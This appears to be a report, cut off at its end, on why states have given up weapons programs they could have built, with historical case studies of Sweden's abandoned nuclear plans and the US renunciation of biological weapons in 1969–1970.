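# Why states have renounced weapons programs they were able to build

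## What renouncing a weapon means and how it has been explained

Renunciation is a state's declared decision to give up a weapon, or a program to build one, that it had or could have had. Sweden dropped its plans for nuclear weapons in 1968. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 and 1970, South Africa took apart a small nuclear arsenal between 1989 and 1991, and Libya traded away its nuclear program in 2003. Most research on such decisions concerns nuclear weapons and starts by asking why so few of the states that tried to build them did so. More than thirty states began nuclear weapons programs but just ten acquired the bomb, according to Gibbons, Herzog and colleagues (2023) in *The Altered Nuclear Order in the Wake of the Russia-Ukraine War*.

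In the early 1960s, governments expected nuclear weapons to spread much further than they did. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. He was drawing on a secret study from his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, which named eight likely newcomers: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of them (China, India, Israel and South Africa) eventually built a bomb, so the list was fairly good. McNamara's mistake was to expect that falling costs would then lead many more states to build one. Carl Robichaud, who retells the episode in the magazine *Asterisk*, traces the pessimism of the time to a belief that the obstacles were technical and that any state able to build a bomb would do so.

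### Why the counts differ

The figure of ten, which counts today's nine nuclear powers and South Africa, is fairly firm. The figure of thirty depends on what counts as beginning a weapons program. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, found that thirty-one countries at least explored the possibility of a program, seventeen launched one and ten acquired deliverable weapons. The number that launched a program is also uncertain, since two abstracts of Bleek's paper, posted within two weeks of each other, give seventeen and sixteen.

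How puzzling renunciation seems depends on which states are counted. Ten of the thirty-one states built the bomb, about a third, which makes giving up look like the normal outcome. But if only the seventeen states that seriously pursued the bomb are counted, most of them built it.

Studies disagree more about inherited weapons. The thirty-four proliferators in Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025), a study of threats against nuclear programs, include Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which were left with Soviet weapons on their soil in 1991. Bleek's list of ten omits them. Weapons that belong to another country raise a similar question. *Not That Bad* (2023), a review of 65 years of nonproliferation, excludes the five NATO countries that have stored American bombs, because they neither own nor control them.

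### Four acts that look alike

People use "giving up the bomb" to mean four different things, which causes some of the confusion. A state may never start a weapons program, although it has the reactors and the scientists. It may start one but stop before it has a weapon, as Sweden and Libya did. It may dismantle a finished arsenal, which only South Africa has done with nuclear weapons it built itself. Or it may hedge, choosing not to build a weapon but deliberately keeping the means to build one later. The overwhelming majority of states that did some weapons work quit well before they had a weapon, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

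Nuclear reversal, or rollback, covers both stopping a program and dismantling an arsenal. It refers to what happens in laboratories and plants, whereas renunciation is a declaration. A government can wind down a program without saying so, or sign a treaty and carry on in secret, as Iraq did before 1991.

Latency and hedging are easy to confuse. Latency means having the materials, plants and skills to build a weapon without having built one. A country that enriches uranium for its power stations has some latency even if its leaders have never considered building a bomb. Hedging requires someone to want the option of building a weapon and to protect it.

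*Never Say Never Again* (2002), by the political scientist Ariel Levite, made hedging central to the subject. Levite described hedging as a national strategy between pursuing the bomb and rolling back a program, and used it to explain why 1960s forecasts of widespread proliferation had not come true. Many states that seemed to have turned away from the bomb had stopped at a point from which they could resume. Levite credited their restraint mainly to the United States, which had created a political climate that encouraged it, and warned that some of them might change course. Narang's *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2016) instead classifies hedging as one of four ways of pursuing a weapon. Researchers who agree on what a hedging state built can therefore still classify it differently, as a case of restraint or as a proliferator.

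Only evidence of intention can settle such cases, and governments hide their intentions better than anything else. Levite (2019) returned to this point in a chapter on reversal, arguing that a lack of good primary documents badly hampers study of the subject.

### What "able to build" requires

A state can renounce a weapon only if it could have built it. The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is obtaining the explosive material, highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that produce it. A state also needs a workable design, a way to deliver the weapon, and an organization able to run the program for years. Gibbons and colleagues list the difficulty of managing such programs among the reasons so few succeeded. *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan 1996) cites an estimate that about thirty countries had the industry and expertise to build a bomb in a crash program.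 Robichaud estimates that two dozen states keep some latent ability to build one as a hedge.

Estimates of how soon a country could build a bomb can differ widely, partly because the people who make them have their own aims. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, Homi Bhabha, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, lobbied for a bomb and said that India could have one in 18 months. American intelligence had estimated that it would take four to five years. India tested a device in 1974.

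Ukraine is the hardest case to classify. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile on its territory, with more than 4,000 weapons. The Dutch think tank HCSS (2025) notes that Ukraine had no operational control over them under Soviet rule but could have developed them into an independent program. Whether it gave up an arsenal or the raw material for one depends on how hard developing that program would have been. Libya raises a similar but smaller doubt, because its program had struggled technically and was still some way from producing a weapon when Libya surrendered it in 2003.

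### The treaties

This report refers often to four international agreements. The 1925 Geneva Protocol bans the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, but it lets states make and store them, and many governments joined while reserving a right to retaliate in kind. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological and toxin weapons, but it created no body to check compliance.

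The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), opened for signature in 1968, recognizes five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members forgo nuclear weapons. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. A member can withdraw on three months' notice by invoking its supreme national interests.

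Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that non-nuclear members keep their word. Under IAEA safeguards, a state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and the agency accounts for them. The weakness of this system is that it relies on the state to declare everything. After inspectors discovered Iraq's covert program in the 1990s, the agency drew up an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access but binds only the states that accept it. Since the NPT also promotes civilian reactors, a member in good standing can lawfully acquire a great deal of latency.

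### Security, politics and norms

When Sagan wrote, most scholars and officials believed that states build nuclear weapons because they face a serious military threat that they cannot meet in another way. Sagan added two alternatives to this security model, one based on domestic politics and one on norms. Researchers still usually start from these three models, as Farago (2025) does. Each model can also be used to explain restraint.

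In the security model, a threatened state either arms itself or relies on a nuclear ally for protection, so it will give up its program when the threat fades or a trustworthy ally offers that protection. Realists, who explain foreign policy by power and threats, read Argentina and Brazil this way. Both ran programs in the 1970s that might have led to weapons, and in 1990 they jointly abandoned them, having not fought each other since 1828. But as Sagan's critique implies, that long peace already existed in the 1970s. He finds no major reduction in threat, and Argentina's defeat in 1982 by Britain, a nuclear power, ought to have made a bomb more attractive. He also objects that scholars see a decision and then work backward to the change in threat that "must" have caused it.

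A state facing a grave threat may still renounce a weapon because it has little military utility, meaning that it adds little to what the state's other weapons already do. Sagan touches on this for chemical weapons. The norm against them held at critical moments partly because commanders feared retaliation in kind and believed they had more effective weapons.

The domestic politics model focuses on those who gain from a program, such as nuclear laboratories, parts of the armed forces, and politicians looking for votes. Sagan's main example is India's 1974 test. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi decided on it with a few advisers and nuclear scientists. Nobody asked the armed services how a bomb would fit their war plans, and the defense minister learned of the final decision only ten days before the test. Public support for Gandhi then rose by a third within a month. Sagan admits that the record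 does not reveal her motive, but these facts are hard to reconcile with a considered response to China.

Applied to renunciation, the model predicts that states end weapons programs when power changes hands at home. A new government can blame the old one for a failed policy. The program's patrons may lose influence to rivals with other interests, such as the exporters and banks in Etel Solingen's economic theory of restraint. Or an outgoing government may not trust its successors with the weapon.

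In Sagan's norms model, weapons work a little like national airlines, which poor countries run at a loss because a modern state is supposed to have one. France made its first decisions to develop a bomb in 1954 and 1955, before the Suez crisis that security accounts usually cite, and West Germany, Italy and Sweden faced much the same Soviet threat without building one. Sagan concludes that French leaders wanted the bomb chiefly as a mark of a great power. The same wish for status can favor renunciation when a weapon loses its prestige. In the 1960s a nuclear test associated a state with admired powers, but by the 1990s it associated a newcomer with North Korea and Iraq. Sagan's model does not separate status from normative pressure, the force of a belief at home or abroad that a weapon is wrong, but the two are different motives.

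Sagan grants that security best explains the largest number of decisions to build weapons. But he argues that different cases have different causes, so historians have to find out which cause applied in each case.

### Coercion and cost

In *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, Herzog (2025) finds five camps in the literature, adding international pressure and the benefits of a treaty itself to earlier explanations. Pressure becomes coercion when one state uses threats or penalties to make another change its behavior.

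Coercion fits poorly with the security model, because a threat from an enemy is also a reason to want the bomb. Pauly adds another difficulty, the assurance dilemma. A threat works only if the target believes that giving in will end the punishment, but the steps that make a threat more believable tend to make the promise to stop less believable. The target may face several demands tied to the same sanctions, so that yielding on one brings no relief. It may face several coercers, one of whom will punish it anyway. Or its concession may reveal past misdeeds and invite new threats. Saddam Hussein came to see Iraq's choice in the 1990s as "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and he defied the inspectors. Pauly recommends that coercers separate their demands, control potential spoilers, and show the target how much they already know.

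By Pauly's count, fifteen of twenty-one attempts to coerce a nuclear program won some concession. That is a high rate for coercion, but it counts concessions as small as closing a single facility or canceling a purchase, so it doesn't measure how often threats ended programs.

Economic cost is the simplest explanation. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed an Indian bomb in the 1960s partly because of estimates that it would cost $42–84 million. Bhabha answered that fifty bombs would cost less than $21 million, but his figure left out the reactors and separation plants. Officials therefore argue about cost, and a minister who already dislikes a weapon will find the higher estimate persuasive.

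### What each explanation predicts in the archives

Leaders' public reasons for renouncing a weapon are weak evidence, because nearly every leader will say that the decision served the national interest. The timing of the decision alone is not much better. Private papers written before anyone knew the outcome are stronger evidence, and what we should expect to find in them depends on which explanation is right.

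| Explanation | Who argues for giving up | When | Private reasons | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading threat or allied protection | Defense planners, intelligence staff | After the threat falls or a guarantee arrives | Attack is unlikely, or an ally would respond | The decision came first |
| Low military utility | Officers who would have to use the weapon | When it competes with other arms for money or a role | Other weapons do the job better | The services fight to keep it |
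| Domestic politics | New leaders, rival agencies, party factions | Around a change of government or a party split | Party unity, control of an agency, distrust of successors | Rival parties and agencies agree throughout |
| Normative pressure | Diplomats, campaigners, scientists | As protest grows or a treaty takes shape | The weapon is wrong, or would disgrace the state | Moral language appears only in speeches |
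| Coercion | Officials who deal with the threatening state | After a threat, once relief looks credible | Giving in will end the punishment | Leaders had decided before the threat |
| Economic cost | Finance officials | During budget rounds | The money is needed elsewhere | The savings were trivial |

Testing Pauly's theory of coercion requires evidence of what the target's leaders believed at each decision, not just evidence that they were threatened. The theory gains support if they gave way only when they came to believe that compliance would bring relief. If a frightening threat alone was enough, assurance mattered less than Pauly thinks.

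More than one explanation can apply to the same decision, as in Ukraine. In July 1990 its parliament voted 355 to 4 for a declaration of sovereignty that included a pledge to keep no nuclear weapons. Sagan reads the pledge as an assertion of independence from Moscow. Public support for keeping the arsenal later rose from 18 percent in May 1992 to as much as 45 percent in the summer of 1993. The United States and its allies warned of economic damage if Ukraine kept the weapons and offered money to help remove them. In November 1994 parliament voted to join the NPT.

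Pressure, money and norms all contributed to Ukraine's decision to give up its weapons. Sagan argues that the norm made the pressure and money effective, because the treaty made a collective threat of sanctions more believable and let Ukrainians see American payments as help in keeping a promise, when they might otherwise have seen a foreign government buying their weapons. He concedes that nobody can know whether Ukraine would have decided differently without the treaty.

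## Sweden gives up its nuclear weapons plans, 1945–1968

Sweden prepared to build nuclear weapons for more than twenty years but never decided to build one. It was a neutral country facing the Soviet Union across the Baltic, with large deposits of low-grade uranium and a strong engineering industry. In the mid-1950s its military leaders and prime minister favored a bomb. The government put off the decision in 1956 and again in 1958. By the time Sweden signed the NPT on 19 August 1968, it had wound down the program.

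Thomas Jonter of Stockholm University wrote much of the archival history. His *Sweden and the Bomb* (2001) draws on the declassified files of the defense research institute. Sweden's nuclear inspectorate had an interest in the findings, since it paid for the study to show the IAEA that all weapons work had stopped. Jonter still concluded that the institute had exceeded the limits set by politicians, contradicting an earlier official inquiry.

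### A weapons program inside a power program

Sweden's National Defence Research Institute, known by its Swedish initials FOA, opened in April 1945. On 17 August, eleven days after Hiroshima, the Supreme Commander's representative asked it for an account of the atomic bomb. FOA's main task was to find out how Sweden could protect itself, but from the start its researchers also looked into making a bomb. In December Gustaf Ljunggren, the head of its chemistry department, proposed building power reactors that would produce plutonium as a by-product, an idea that shaped the whole program. This reversed the American approach, in which weapons came first and civilian energy was the by-product.

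A state-controlled company, AB Atomenergi, took over reactor development in 1947 and agreed two years later to share its research with FOA. FOA would design the weapon, while the company would supply the uranium, the reactors and the plant for extracting plutonium.

The engineers wanted reactors that could run on natural, unenriched Swedish uranium. The United States would not sell enriched uranium at the time, and a Swedish enrichment plant looked too expensive. A reactor fueled with natural uranium cannot use ordinary water to slow its neutrons, because the water absorbs too many of them, but it can use heavy water, which absorbs very few. This plan for self-sufficiency became known as the "Swedish line", or the "Swedish way", as Jonter translates it in *Nuclear weapons research in Sweden*.

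The heavy-water design also suited the military. Some of the uranium in a reactor's fuel turns into plutonium-239, which can be used in a bomb. If the fuel stays in the reactor for as long as a power company would like, another form, plutonium-240, builds up and spoils the plutonium for weapons. FOA wanted no more than 2 percent plutonium-240. A heavy-water power station could therefore serve a weapons program if its operators changed the fuel often and Sweden had a reprocessing plant to separate the plutonium from the spent fuel.

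Sweden's nuclear weapons plans were secret until the military argued for them in public. The head of the air force called for Swedish nuclear weapons in 1952, and the Supreme Commander, Nils Swedlund, did the same in a published defense plan in 1954. Swedlund wanted them mainly for use against an invasion and secondarily as a deterrent. By 1955 the defense research agency, FOA, was considering a tactical weapon that an aircraft or a torpedo could carry, weighing about 100 kilograms and containing 6 kilograms of plutonium. Planners later settled on a stock of 100 weapons.

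In July 1958 FOA offered the politicians two research programs: a "device program" to prepare for production, and a "protection program" to study nuclear weapons only for the purpose of defending against them. Parliament chose the protection program, and the government's bill excluded research "aimed directly at the design of atomic weapons". On paper the two programs were fairly close in size. The device program needed 395 people and about 120 million kronor, and the protection program needed 283 people and about 100 million.

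Under a policy it called "freedom of action," the government would neither build the bomb nor lose the ability to build it. This hedging put FOA in an awkward position, because the institute had to keep a future decision to build the bomb possible without doing the research that decision would require. In 1960 the government forbade FOA to gather technical and economic information for manufacturing weapons. That spring, AB Atomenergi delivered detailed, costed studies of plutonium production that FOA had ordered. From the fiscal year 1962/63, the ban no longer appeared in FOA's instructions.

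In 1985 the journalist Christer Larsson set off a public dispute by writing in the magazine *Ny Teknik* that a small circle of ministers, officers and scientists had misled parliament. A government inquiry led by the lawyer Olof Forssberg concluded in 1987 that FOA had always kept within its limits. Jonter disagrees with both. He finds that FOA overstepped the limits on a few occasions, but that the defense minister must have known, and that members of the parliamentary defense committee had the right to read the secret files. Most members of parliament never looked into the matter. Jonter suspects that the government used the label "protection research" partly to escape criticism.

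### How close Sweden came

Larsson also wrote that by 1965 Sweden was six months from its first weapon. The publisher's description of a 2016 book by Jonter says Sweden was "very close to putting a bomb together" in the 1960s. Jonter's own estimates are longer. In 2001 he judged that Sweden could probably have produced a weapon within two years of deciding to, and *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (Jonter 2010) says "within a few years".

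The planners of the time made estimates too, and Jonter reports them one by one.

| Year of estimate | Plan | Time to a first weapon | Cost in millions of kronor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | A large graphite reactor, 5–10 weapons a year | About 8 years, probably longer | 450 |
| 1955 | Heavy-water reactors, 3 weapons a year | 8–10 years, perhaps 2 fewer with more effort | 250, then 30 a year |
| 1958 | Research leading to a prototype | About 7 years from a decision in 1959 | 120 |
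| 1962 | 100 tactical weapons | 10 years | 1,115–1,988, depending on reactor and delivery system |
| 1965 | 100 weapons, with a reactor built for the purpose | 5.5 years from a decision | 1,950 |

The costs cannot be compared directly, because the 1958 figure covers only research and the later ones include aircraft or missiles, but the dates are more informative. Between 1958 and 1962, the expected date of the first weapon slipped from 1966 to 1972 because the weapons plan depended on a civilian reactor program that was running late. In 1965, after twenty years of work, the planners still thought a weapon was more than five years away.

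Sweden lacked the plutonium for a weapon. FOA used about 0.7 kilograms in its entire history, less than an eighth of what its 1955 design needed for one weapon, and that plutonium was on loan from abroad. The Ågesta reactor, which opened south of Stockholm in 1963 to heat a suburb, might have made 18 to 20 kilograms a year, enough for two weapons by the planners' count, but it had no equipment for changing fuel while it was running. A much larger reactor at Marviken, which never went into operation, could have made 125 kilograms a year, according to a 1962 calculation by ASEA, the engineering firm that was to build it.

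Sweden also had no reprocessing plant. In April 1962 AB Atomenergi finished a preliminary design for one at Sannäs on the west coast, which would have cost 116 million kronor to set up and 21 million a year to run. The company bought land there but never built the plant. Sweden also lacked enough heavy water that was free from inspections. The United States sold it cheaply, but only if the buyer agreed not to use it for weapons, and it was doubtful that Norway could supply the rest.

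Jonter is therefore right to rule out six months, but his estimate of two years also looks too short. He takes it from a general scheme by the political scientist Stephen Meyer, who allowed at most two years to any state with an advanced nuclear industry, and not from a Swedish schedule. Erik Haeffner, who led the planning of the reprocessing plant, estimated in 1960 that it would take nine months to plan and two and a half years to build, so the plant alone would have taken more than three years. The memorandum that the Supreme Commander approved in 1965 gave five and a half years for the whole path to production. Sweden might have skipped some steps to build a single crude device. On these figures, "a few years" means roughly three to six.

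Cost alone would not have stopped the Swedish weapons program, but no institution wanted to pay for it. In 1962, planners working for the Supreme Commander calculated that 100 weapons would take 5 percent of the defense budget over ten years, or 2.7 percent over fifteen. At a meeting in October 1960, AB Atomenergi's managing director objected to paying 60 million kronor for a reprocessing plant that would serve both civilian and military purposes. FOA's head of physics replied that the armed forces were unlikely to pay for it either.

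### The party, the voters and the Americans

*Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter 2019) centers on Tage Erlander, the Social Democratic prime minister from 1946 to 1969. Erlander had studied some physics at university, read scientific papers on nuclear research and at first favored a Swedish bomb. By 1955 the Conservative Party wanted one too, but his own party was divided. The cabinet first discussed the question that November, and the Social Democrats' board took it up in February 1956.

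At the board meeting, Inga Thorsson, who led the Federation of Social Democratic Women, announced that her organization would publicly oppose the bomb. Erlander proposed waiting. He argued that Sweden did not yet know enough about the technology and that a Swedish decision would complicate the disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. The board agreed to postpone the matter until 1958, and Thorsson and a cabinet minister, Ulla Lindström, left in protest. Nobody had to change their mind to accept the delay, because supporters of the bomb could continue technical preparations and opponents could continue campaigning.

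Opponents of nuclear weapons made better use of the time than supporters did. In 1958 twenty-one authors, academics and church leaders signed a petition that grew into a national campaign, and labor unions, churches and temperance societies joined the opposition. Swedish newspapers and magazines printed nearly 3,000 articles on the question between 1954 and 1959. In 1957, 40 percent of Swedes supported acquiring nuclear weapons, 36 percent opposed it and 24 percent were unsure. By 1965 support had fallen to 17 percent and opposition had risen to 69 percent. These two polls, eight years apart, don't show when opponents became a majority.

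Erlander began to have doubts about building a bomb in 1957, but kept them from his party colleagues. In December 1958 he announced a party committee with members from both sides, and a year later the committee recommended leaving the decision until at least the mid-1960s. In 1961 he told his foreign minister, Östen Undén, that a bomb would make Sweden more vulnerable.

American policy also affected the program. Until 1953 Washington's chief aim was to keep Sweden from getting nuclear materials, know-how and equipment, according to Jonter's *Sverige, USA och kärnenergin* (1999), a study of American nuclear policy toward Sweden. It then changed its approach, and under an agreement of January 1956 Sweden could buy enriched uranium and heavy water for research if it promised not to use them for weapons. At the end of the 1950s the United States cut its uranium prices sharply. A Swedish investigation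 in 1959 found that domestic uranium would cost 70 percent more than American uranium.

The Swedes suspected that the low price was political, and in January 1963 Jan Rydberg, a nuclear chemist who had worked on FOA's plutonium research, asked Glenn Seaborg, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, whether it was. Seaborg denied it, then asked whether Sweden was planning a weapon and made clear that Washington would strongly disapprove of one. Jonter left open in 2001 whether the price cut was a deliberate strategy, but wrote without qualification in 2019 that the United States cut the price to limit the spread of weapons. The United States certainly opposed a Swedish bomb, since its National Security Council adopted that position as policy in 1960. By then Sweden had also come to depend on American missile technology, which gave Washington a second means of pressure.

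Cheap enriched uranium undermined Ljunggren's 1945 idea, because a power company that could buy it had no reason to pay for heavy-water reactors. In 1965 a private Swedish consortium ordered the country's first commercial light-water reactor, and the following year the United States guaranteed Sweden's uranium supply for thirty years. The Swedish uranium works at Ranstad, designed to produce 120 tonnes a year, produced about 213 tonnes in all. According to a review in the history journal Connections, the core argument of Jonter's 2016 book is that Sweden made the weapon depend on American technology by putting it inside the civilian program.

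The alternative was a reactor built only to make plutonium. AB Atomenergi's engineers recommended one in 1958, 1960 and 1964 because it would be cheaper and simpler than a reactor that served both civilian and military purposes. But the government could not have presented such a reactor as a civilian project, and would have had to ask parliament openly for a weapons program.

### The armed forces lose interest

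As late as February 1962, the Supreme Commander's planners concluded that the benefits of nuclear weapons outweighed the risks, but the consensus behind that view was already weakening. The Kennedy administration was moving away from massive retaliation, the doctrine of answering an attack with immediate nuclear destruction, and Swedish officers began to reconsider what Swedish nuclear weapons would be for. The army and navy expected the air force to get most of the nuclear money, while the air force wanted to protect funding for an expensive new fighter aircraft. In 1965 the Supreme Commander left nuclear weapons out of his defense plan and called them a political matter.

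The officers had stopped ranking the bomb above other equipment, as one would expect if military utility decided the case. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because they still wanted to keep the option of building it. In the same year they discussed spending 50 million kronor on construction work and on storing raw materials, so that production could start quickly.

A belief in American protection made it easier for Sweden to give up its plans. In 1960 the US National Security Council decided that the United States should be ready to help Sweden against a Soviet attack, as part of a NATO or UN response. Jonter finds no evidence that Washington ever told the Swedish government about this decision. Swedish commanders nevertheless seem to have sensed a change in American attitudes and concluded that the US nuclear umbrella covered them. That belief may help explain why officers and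 Conservatives gave in during the 1960s, but it can't explain why the government had postponed the decision in 1956 and 1958.

### How postponement became a decision

For about eight years, the government could easily put off a decision. The civilian program was developing heavy-water reactors anyway, FOA was studying weapons under the label of protection research, and both supporters and opponents of the weapon could hope to win later. But by 1965, civilian engineers were planning their reactors without regard to the weapon, so keeping the option open would require money for a purely military purpose.

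FOA asked for 6 million kronor in the 1966 budget to begin that work. The government granted 3 million and restricted it to other research, such as long-term defense planning. Jonter dates the end of the program, in practice, to this budget, which did not require any minister to declare that Sweden was giving up the bomb. Parliament later accepted that nuclear weapons were not in Sweden's interest, when it passed the 1968 defense bill. FOA closed its plutonium laboratory by 1972.

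Postponement had this effect because a state has to maintain a nuclear option. Laboratories can preserve the knowledge fairly cheaply, but a state that wants to stay within a few years of a weapon must also make decisions about reactors, fuel and reprocessing that suit a weapons program. A government that avoids those decisions leaves them to power companies and finance officials, who have other priorities. Erlander probably did not foresee all of this in 1956. Jonter nonetheless finds it hard to imagine the outcome without Erlander's skillful management. The dates support this view at least as far as the party is concerned, because delay kept the Social Democrats together until little of the weapons option remained for its supporters to defend.

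### Whether the norm came first

Moral opposition to the bomb inside Sweden came well before the military lost interest in it. Thorsson's federation declared against the bomb in February 1956, and Undén proposed at the United Nations in January 1957 that nuclear tests be paused. The Supreme Commander's planners were still recommending the bomb in 1962, and the Supreme Commander did not drop the request until 1965.

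The NPT, which put the international norm against acquiring nuclear weapons into a treaty, came two years after the government had refused to pay for preparations, too late to have caused the decision. The prospect of an agreement mattered earlier because it gave Erlander a respectable reason to wait. Even the military planners of 1962 wrote that Sweden should stop its preparations and destroy its plants if states agreed to ban nuclear weapons. Jonter listed stronger nonproliferation norms among the causes in 2010, but the list that closes his 2019 article omits them and names public opposition, the conflict between civilian and military aims, and American policy.

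Erlander's surviving reasons were more political and strategic than moral. His diary shows him worrying that the issue would split his party, and in 1961 he argued to Undén on security grounds. Moral opposition to the bomb seems to have affected him as a political problem. People who thought the bomb was wrong won the delay because they were numerous and organized enough to make a yes vote dangerous for the government. Without them, parliament might well have approved the device program in 1958, when the military was united and slightly more Swedes supported a bomb than opposed it. But their opposition alone did not rule out a Swedish bomb. If American fuel had stayed expensive, Sweden would probably have kept building reactors suited to making plutonium, and a later government could have reconsidered the question.

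A fading threat explains less of Sweden's decision to give up nuclear weapons. Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia the day after Sweden signed the NPT, and Sweden still ratified the treaty in January 1970.

### Sweden in NATO

In the 1960s, Swedish officers inferred from hints that the United States would protect their country. Sweden joined NATO in March 2024, ending two centuries outside military alliances, and now has a treaty commitment from an alliance that includes three nuclear powers. The value of that commitment depends on whether Swedes trust the United States to honor it. In March 2025, President Emmanuel Macron of France offered to discuss extending French nuclear protection to European allies.

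That offer gives Sweden a choice it did not have under neutrality. In 1962, the planners concluded that any Swedish weapon had to be made in Sweden, because obtaining one from another country would have compromised the country's non-alignment. Sweden is no longer non-aligned, so a debate about nuclear protection no longer has to be about a Swedish bomb. An independent program would be harder to justify than in 1958 and, in one respect, harder to start. Sweden would have to leave or break the NPT, and it no longer has the heavy-water reactor program that was meant to supply the plutonium.

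## The United States gives up biological weapons, 1969–1970

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that some organisms make. Unlike Sweden, which had dropped a weapon it never built, the United States already had these weapons. American scientists had worked on them since 1942, and the army kept them in refrigerated bunkers. Nixon gave them up without a treaty and asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return.

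Neither Nixon nor Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, mentioned the decision to give up biological weapons in his memoirs (Wampler 2001, *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*). The best evidence is therefore the minutes and memoranda of the time. *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni 2014) reprints many of them.

### The arsenal in 1969

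The program began during the Second World War at Camp Detrick in Maryland, later Fort Detrick, which remained its research center. In 1953 the government built a plant at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas to produce germs in quantity. Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in these weapons, lists seven agents in the stockpile of the late 1960s in *Biological warfare*, a 2000 book review in Issues in Science and Technology. The bacteria that cause anthrax and tularemia were meant to kill people, and the agents of brucellosis, Q fever and Venezuelan equine encephalitis to make them too ill to fight. The stockpile also held two toxins, the lethal botulinum and the incapacitating staphylococcal enterotoxin B. The army loaded these agents into small bomblets and aircraft spray tanks.

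The officers in charge described smaller stocks than the large volumes Tucker writes of. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Nixon that the stocks amounted to pounds, not tons, and a 1970 Pentagon inventory listed 220 pounds of anthrax. Stocks of crop diseases were larger. Living agents decay, and replacing the lost wheat rust alone took 16 tons a year, at a cost of $800,000. Pine Bluff was more important than the stocks because, according to Wheeler, it could start production within 30 days. For killing people, then, the United States had something closer to a latent capability than a large arsenal.

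The United States also had no settled idea of when to use these weapons. In October 1969, the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for foreign and military policy, wrote that no coherent national policy existed. The government had renounced the first use of lethal germs but kept the option of using incapacitating germs and crop diseases first if the president approved.

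### Scandals about chemicals

The biological program became a political problem because of accidents and controversies involving chemicals. In 1968 an open-air nerve gas test at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah went wrong and killed 3,000 sheep, by Tucker's figure. The army was dumping old chemical munitions at sea. In Vietnam, American forces used herbicides to clear cover and destroy crops, and they used tear gas in ways that drew criticism abroad. The government had justified the gas as a humane means of riot control, but the NSC staff conceded that its use had gone well beyond this. Troops were firing it together with high explosives.

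On 30 April 1969 Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense and a former congressman, asked Kissinger for an immediate NSC study of chemical and biological weapons because he expected criticism of the programs to grow. Criticism did grow. In July, nerve gas leaked at an American depot on Okinawa, a Japanese island then under US administration, and the government had to promise to remove its chemical weapons from the island. Congress passed restrictions on moving these weapons and testing them in the open air, which became law on 19 November, according to the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970).

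Officials, journalists and protesters used one abbreviation, CBW, for chemical and biological warfare, so a leak of nerve gas damaged the biological weapons program as well. Laird disliked the term and told his staff that summer to stop using it. He wanted to keep chemical weapons and thought being grouped with biological weapons made them harder to defend.

Scientists outside the government campaigned against biological weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of Kissinger's, had encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against biological warfare, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012). He gave Kissinger studies arguing that germ weapons carried high risks and were of little use to the United States. In September 1969 he also circulated a 13-page paper, listed in the Meselson CBW Archive's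 *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*, on the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which the United States had never ratified. Wampler finds that officials were already thinking along similar lines, so Meselson probably strengthened a case that had support inside the government. His access to Kissinger still mattered, since few critics of the Vietnam War had any.

### The study

Kissinger ordered the review on 28 May 1969 in National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59). He asked the departments to examine the threat from other countries, the usefulness of American weapons, the rules for testing and storing them, and the case for ratifying the Geneva Protocol. An interdepartmental group under Ronald Spiers of the State Department was to combine the answers.

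The president's science advisers finished their own study that summer. They recommended that the United States renounce all offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy its stocks. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, endorsed the recommendations and sent them to Kissinger in October. He also advised Nixon to publicize any such decision widely, because years of unclear policy had left the public cynical.

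The Pentagon was slower, and its contribution ran so late that Kissinger had to move the deadline to October, according to the summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. In August, Laird told the official in charge that he wanted to be consulted while the papers were being drafted, and reminded him that Laird himself had requested the study. When the Pentagon submitted its views, Laird's office recommended research for defense only, while the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the weapons.

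The main argument against the weapons was that retaliating with them would take too long. If an enemy spread a disease over American troops or cities, nobody would fall ill for perhaps two weeks, by DuBridge's estimate, while the germs incubated, and doctors might at first take the outbreak for a natural one. The government would then have to identify the attacker and deliver its own germs, and the enemy's population would not fall ill for another two weeks or so. By then a war in Europe might be over. The NSC staff concluded that retaliation in kind could be neither timely nor effective and would probably achieve no military objective.

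The staff also objected that commanders could not predict how far the germs would spread or how many people would fall ill, and that in an all-out war nuclear weapons would already have destroyed the same targets. Incapacitating germs seemed useful only for a first strike against a poor country that was unprepared and could not hit back. The staff judged that keeping a full capability would do unacceptable political damage, with no military advantage to offset it.

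### The Joint Chiefs on their own

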